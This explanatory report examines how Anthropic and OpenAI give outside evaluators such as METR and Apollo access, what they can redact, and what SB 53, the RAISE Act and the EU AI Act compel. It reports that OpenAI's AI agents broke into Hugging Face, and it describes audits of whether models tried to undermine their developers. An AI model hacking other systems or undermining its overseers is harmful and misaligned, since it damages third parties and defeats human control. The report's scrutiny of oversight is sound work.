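### Anthropic's three tiers of access

In October 2026 Anthropic introduced stronger rights for some evaluators. It sorts evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without permission.

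METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's publications and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture details. METR can describe the kind of material removed and say whether it considers the removal justified.

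Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators keeping permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic set up this scheme voluntarily.

These terms did not cover the study of 5 November, which McCandlish described as separate work that had begun well before. Under the new rules, Anthropic would have had to fit its redactions into the agreed categories. How much more the public would have learned depends on how broadly the two sides interpret those categories, since much of the information about research speed might also reveal something about a model's architecture.

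The lowest tier gives the company the most room to report selectively. If ten specialist evaluators each need permission to publish, Anthropic could release seven favourable reviews and hold back three unfavourable ones without editing any of them. Nothing suggests that it has done this. A public list of the reviews it has commissioned would let outsiders check whether any were withheld.

### OpenAI's four assessors

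OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that public reports from independent assessors can give people a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk. OpenAI also cited its commitments under the White House accord that leading AI companies had signed in September.

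An earlier investigation had shown how little outsiders can check in a few days. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit examined what had happened. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong or missing key details. Evaluators with access to every file can still overlook a withheld result if they don't have time to read the files.

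The new engagements last longer but are limited in what they cover. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's proposal for such assessments. A second METR assessment still depends on agreement about its scope.

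In a six-week first engagement, Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended. This could reveal important gaps in the company's testing, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. OpenAI and Transluce also plan an eight-week assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. An evaluator who learns which results managers saw before a release can more easily notice if one is missing from the system card.

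Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo published the most detailed terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers and that models have not tried to do so in internal use. It will publish two reports, with a list of the questions it could not answer.

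OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

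For example, an OpenAI engineer might tell Apollo that the team ran a safety test three times and reported only the best result. If Apollo finds the other two runs in the logs, it does not need OpenAI's attestation. If Apollo does not find them, OpenAI can decline to confirm the engineer's account, and the public learns only that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

The rule is defensible because an employee can misremember a test or know only some of the facts, and without it OpenAI would have no chance to correct the mistake before publication. But a company may confirm flattering statements more readily than damaging ones.

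Suppose Apollo collects ten statements that it can't verify, of which six support OpenAI's claims and four contradict them. OpenAI attests to the six and to one of the four. Readers then see seven statements, 86% of them favourable. If Apollo also reports the three refusals, readers can calculate that between 60% and 90% of all ten are favourable. They can do this only if Apollo reports every refusal, not just the ones it considers important.

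OpenAI also decides which employees the assessors can approach. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Suppose five of 100 employees know about an unreported test. An evaluator who interviews 20 employees at random has a 68% chance of meeting at least one who knows. If the company selects the 20, it can reduce that chance to zero.

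Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and sets different terms for each assessor. Mowshowitz welcomed the projects but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

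OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models most important for the safety claims in question.

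The agreements differ in what each company can keep from the public, and in how much the evaluator can reveal about it:

| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Any non-public information about itself, or all of METR's non-public findings about it if it left in time | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
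| METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| METR in Anthropic's highest tier | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | The kind of material removed, and whether METR thinks the removal is justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, and employees' statements that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms | How redactions and refused attestations affect the conclusions |

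### What the law can compel

All these evaluators see what a company agrees to show them. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the full version of METR's report on Anthropic, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Laws passed since 2024 also give some authorities a right to information about AI tests, though most of these laws require summaries, not complete records.

Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary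 of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The summaries sent to the office are exempt from California's public records law.

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years, which preserves the evidence for a later investigation. The law does not require a log of every test, so a developer could leave a test out of both the summary and the unredacted version. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a summary that omits the one alarming result could fall under that ban. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

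New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to keep the records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she secured amendments that brought it closer to California's law, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a new state office for oversight. Illinois's SB 315 also covers frontier developers, according to METR.

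The EU's AI Act gives authorities the strongest access. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation covering their testing process and evaluation results. For models released before then, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission can request this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete or misleading information.

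If the Commission requested the results of all evaluations, it would get a nearly complete record, though it would still rely on the company to list them. The Commission can also run its own evaluation, but that would not reveal the company's earlier private runs.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that describes how developers can meet their duties. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what this means. They note that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. A company could therefore give an evaluator a week with a restricted version of a model and argue that this was appropriate.

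California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on older laws, namely public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also alleges that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of its lack of transparency and its misrepresentations. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

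If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. A court can punish a company that destroys or conceals evidence, which no embedded evaluator can do. But a lawsuit is slow and usually begins after someone has noticed harm.

### Employees who report what is missing

An employee may know about a test that appears in no report or log, but companies can discourage employees from speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after press reports.

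SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but not proof. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

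The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the authority to investigate, but not reports to outside evaluators. A safety researcher who discovers a withheld result therefore has more legal protection if she reports it to the attorney general than if she tells a METR employee working in the same office. The law also wouldn't protect her for revealing that the company had hidden a poor score on an ordinary coding benchmark, because that poses no catastrophic risk.

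The EU's general whistleblowing law has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, who may see test results, as well as employees. It protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, reported in October 2026, shows why it matters who receives the information researchers share. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason for their dismissal was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

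The researchers regard the terms for outside assessors in OpenAI's November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access, and argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

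OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling who receives confidential information, because a leak could expose its models or its customers. With its approved lists and attestations, employees at least know which conversations are permitted. But Mowshowitz warns that the dismissals may deter the remaining staff from talking to evaluators. An employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs over an outside collaboration may answer an assessor's questions without volunteering that another test was run.
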